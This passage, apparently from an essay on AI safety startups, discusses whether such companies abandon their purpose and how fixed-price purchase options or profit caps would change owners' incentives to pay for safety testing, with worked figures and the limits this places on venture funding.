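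Some people complain that safety companies nearly always abandon their purpose. Landes and Mawby say they don't know of enough examples to call it a pattern. They consider Anthropic the strongest example, because it began explicitly as a safety company and now clearly accelerates the development of the most advanced AI. They add that it has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and they leave open whether it has done more good than harm.

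A commenter on Thibodeau's post suggested that a startup could remove the temptation in advance by selling someone the option to buy the company at a fixed price. Its owners would then gain nothing from making it worth more than that price. The $1 billion price the commenter had in mind would make no difference to the startup in the example, but a price of $100 million would reverse its decision. The training environments would then be worth 25% of $100 million, or $25 million, to the owners, while the safety tests would still be worth $30 million.

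Weiss warns that limiting investors' profits makes it harder to raise money and can make owners less willing to give up short-term profit for safety. The limit is a more basic problem for a venture fund, which relies on one or two huge successes to cover all its failures. A fund with 5% of a company would receive at most $5 million from a $100 million sale. The cap that would keep this company on safety work would also rule out the returns most venture funds need.
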